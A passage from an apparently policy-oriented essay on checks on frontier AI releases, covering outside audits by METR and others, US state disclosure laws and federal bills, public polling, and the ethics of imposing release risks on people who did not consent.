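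This is progress, because when Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies, all of them scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Outside scrutiny has also already helped, since Anthropic found the fourth of its 2026 test incidents while gathering records for METR.

The right to ask for a delay may matter more than the right to redact, because people can still learn about risks before a release from a report with a few details missing, but not from a complete report that comes out a month afterwards. OpenAI could reduce this problem by agreeing that no delay would run past the release date.

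Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because a bank examiner works for a public body that can order the bank to change, while METR's access and right to publish do not let it stop a release. METR's staff can improve the evidence and make objections better informed, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

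### State laws and federal bills

American states have mostly required companies to disclose more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report a critical incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

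California's law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine makes promises more credible but gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague, because a company that promises to pause at a specific test score is easier to fine than one that promises to act "as appropriate". An outside audit would help only if it examined the quality of the promises as well as whether the company had kept them.

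Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so.

On 4 December 2026, Congress had three main AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI publication Transformer. None would override stronger state laws. The table sorts these proposals and the other checks by what they mainly require.

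| Check | Type | Main provisions | Approach it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Audit, voluntary | Reports that Anthropic may redact narrowly | Disciplined risk-taking |
| OpenAI's assessors | Audit, voluntary | Reports that OpenAI may redact or ask to delay | Disciplined risk-taking |
| California SB 53 | Reporting duty | Framework, incident reports in 15 days | Disciplined risk-taking |
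| New York RAISE Act | Reporting duty | Framework, incident reports in 72 hours | Disciplined risk-taking |
| Illinois SB 315 | Reporting duty and audit | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Disciplined risk-taking |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Audit, with a power to block | No binding federal safety standards | Both, since release goes ahead unless officials object |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Audit, with a power to block | Government evaluators inside companies, liability to third parties | Both, for the same reason |
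| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Prior permission | Approval before an advanced model's release | Strong precaution |

A regulator's power to block a release and a developer's duty to get permission have opposite defaults. If the regulator is short of staff or the evidence is unclear, the model is released under a power to block but held back under a duty to get permission. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would therefore come closest to making developers prove their case, although how close would depend on what officials required for approval.

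Requiring prior permission would not by itself settle who is accountable. After a disaster, a developer could point to the government's approval, and officials could say they had relied on the developer's tests. The SAFE AI Act would address this more directly by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A law could combine permission with that liability, so that a company with approval to release a model would still be responsible for the consequences. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and developers could release several new models in that time.

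### What the public can say

Giddens wanted political debate about technology as well as expert scrutiny. He said in the lecture that nobody can describe a risk without referring to some value, so choosing between conflicting risks is a political decision as well as a technical one. He thought politics should give public discussion of technology "some institutional form", since at the time it involved mainly special interest groups. These groups could raise an issue, but he believed only parliamentary politics could reconcile competing interests and balance one risk against another.

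In October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). This is good evidence that companies cannot assume public support for their pace, but we can infer little from it about any particular release. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still want hospitals to get a model that finds flaws in their software, and the pollsters did not ask what people would give up for a slower pace. The poll also covered only Americans, while the models reach people in many countries.

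A hearing before a major release would come closer to what Giddens had in mind. The developer would present its evidence and answer questions, and legislators could compare the case for release with the case for waiting. The Wingspread version of strong precaution would also give the people affected a part in the decision. Either process would need some closed sessions, because publicly debating a newly discovered weakness in cryptography could reveal it.

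### Risks that people did not choose

Even a careful, well-informed company takes chances with other people's safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Giddens counted mountaineers among admired risk-takers, but their example does not answer this complaint, because they mostly risk their own lives.

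Supporters of release can reply that delay also harms people who did not choose it, such as patients who suffer while a company or regulator holds back a model that could help to find a treatment or repair a hospital's software. The need for consent therefore does not always favour caution. A society also cannot require everyone's consent to every risk, because that would forbid almost everything, including driving, which puts pedestrians at risk without their agreement.

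The harm from releasing a model and the harm from withholding it are not always equal. A company that releases a model creates a new danger and earns money from the model, while one that withholds it usually leaves people with the dangers they already had. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, although this matters less if the model would clearly save lives. Release may also benefit different people from those who bear the risk. Giddens acknowledged that new technology expands choice unevenly, according to class and income.

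In an invented example, a release is worth $50 to each of 100 million users and gives each of a billion people, including the users, an extra one-in-10-million chance of death. The benefits total $5 billion, and about 100 deaths are expected. If society would pay $10 million to prevent one death, those deaths count as a $1 billion loss, and the release passes a cost-benefit test. But 900 million people bear the risk without any benefit. At the same valuation, the developer would owe each of them $1, or $900 million in all.

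The developer could probably not pay non-users individually, but it could spend the money on things that protect them, such as repairs to widely used software or a compensation fund. If it refused, non-users would have good reason to object, even though the total benefits exceeded the total harm. Similarly, a government that holds back a useful model for everyone's safety could pay for other ways to help the people who lose most by waiting. Neither payment would make a risk of extinction acceptable, because nobody would be left to compensate.
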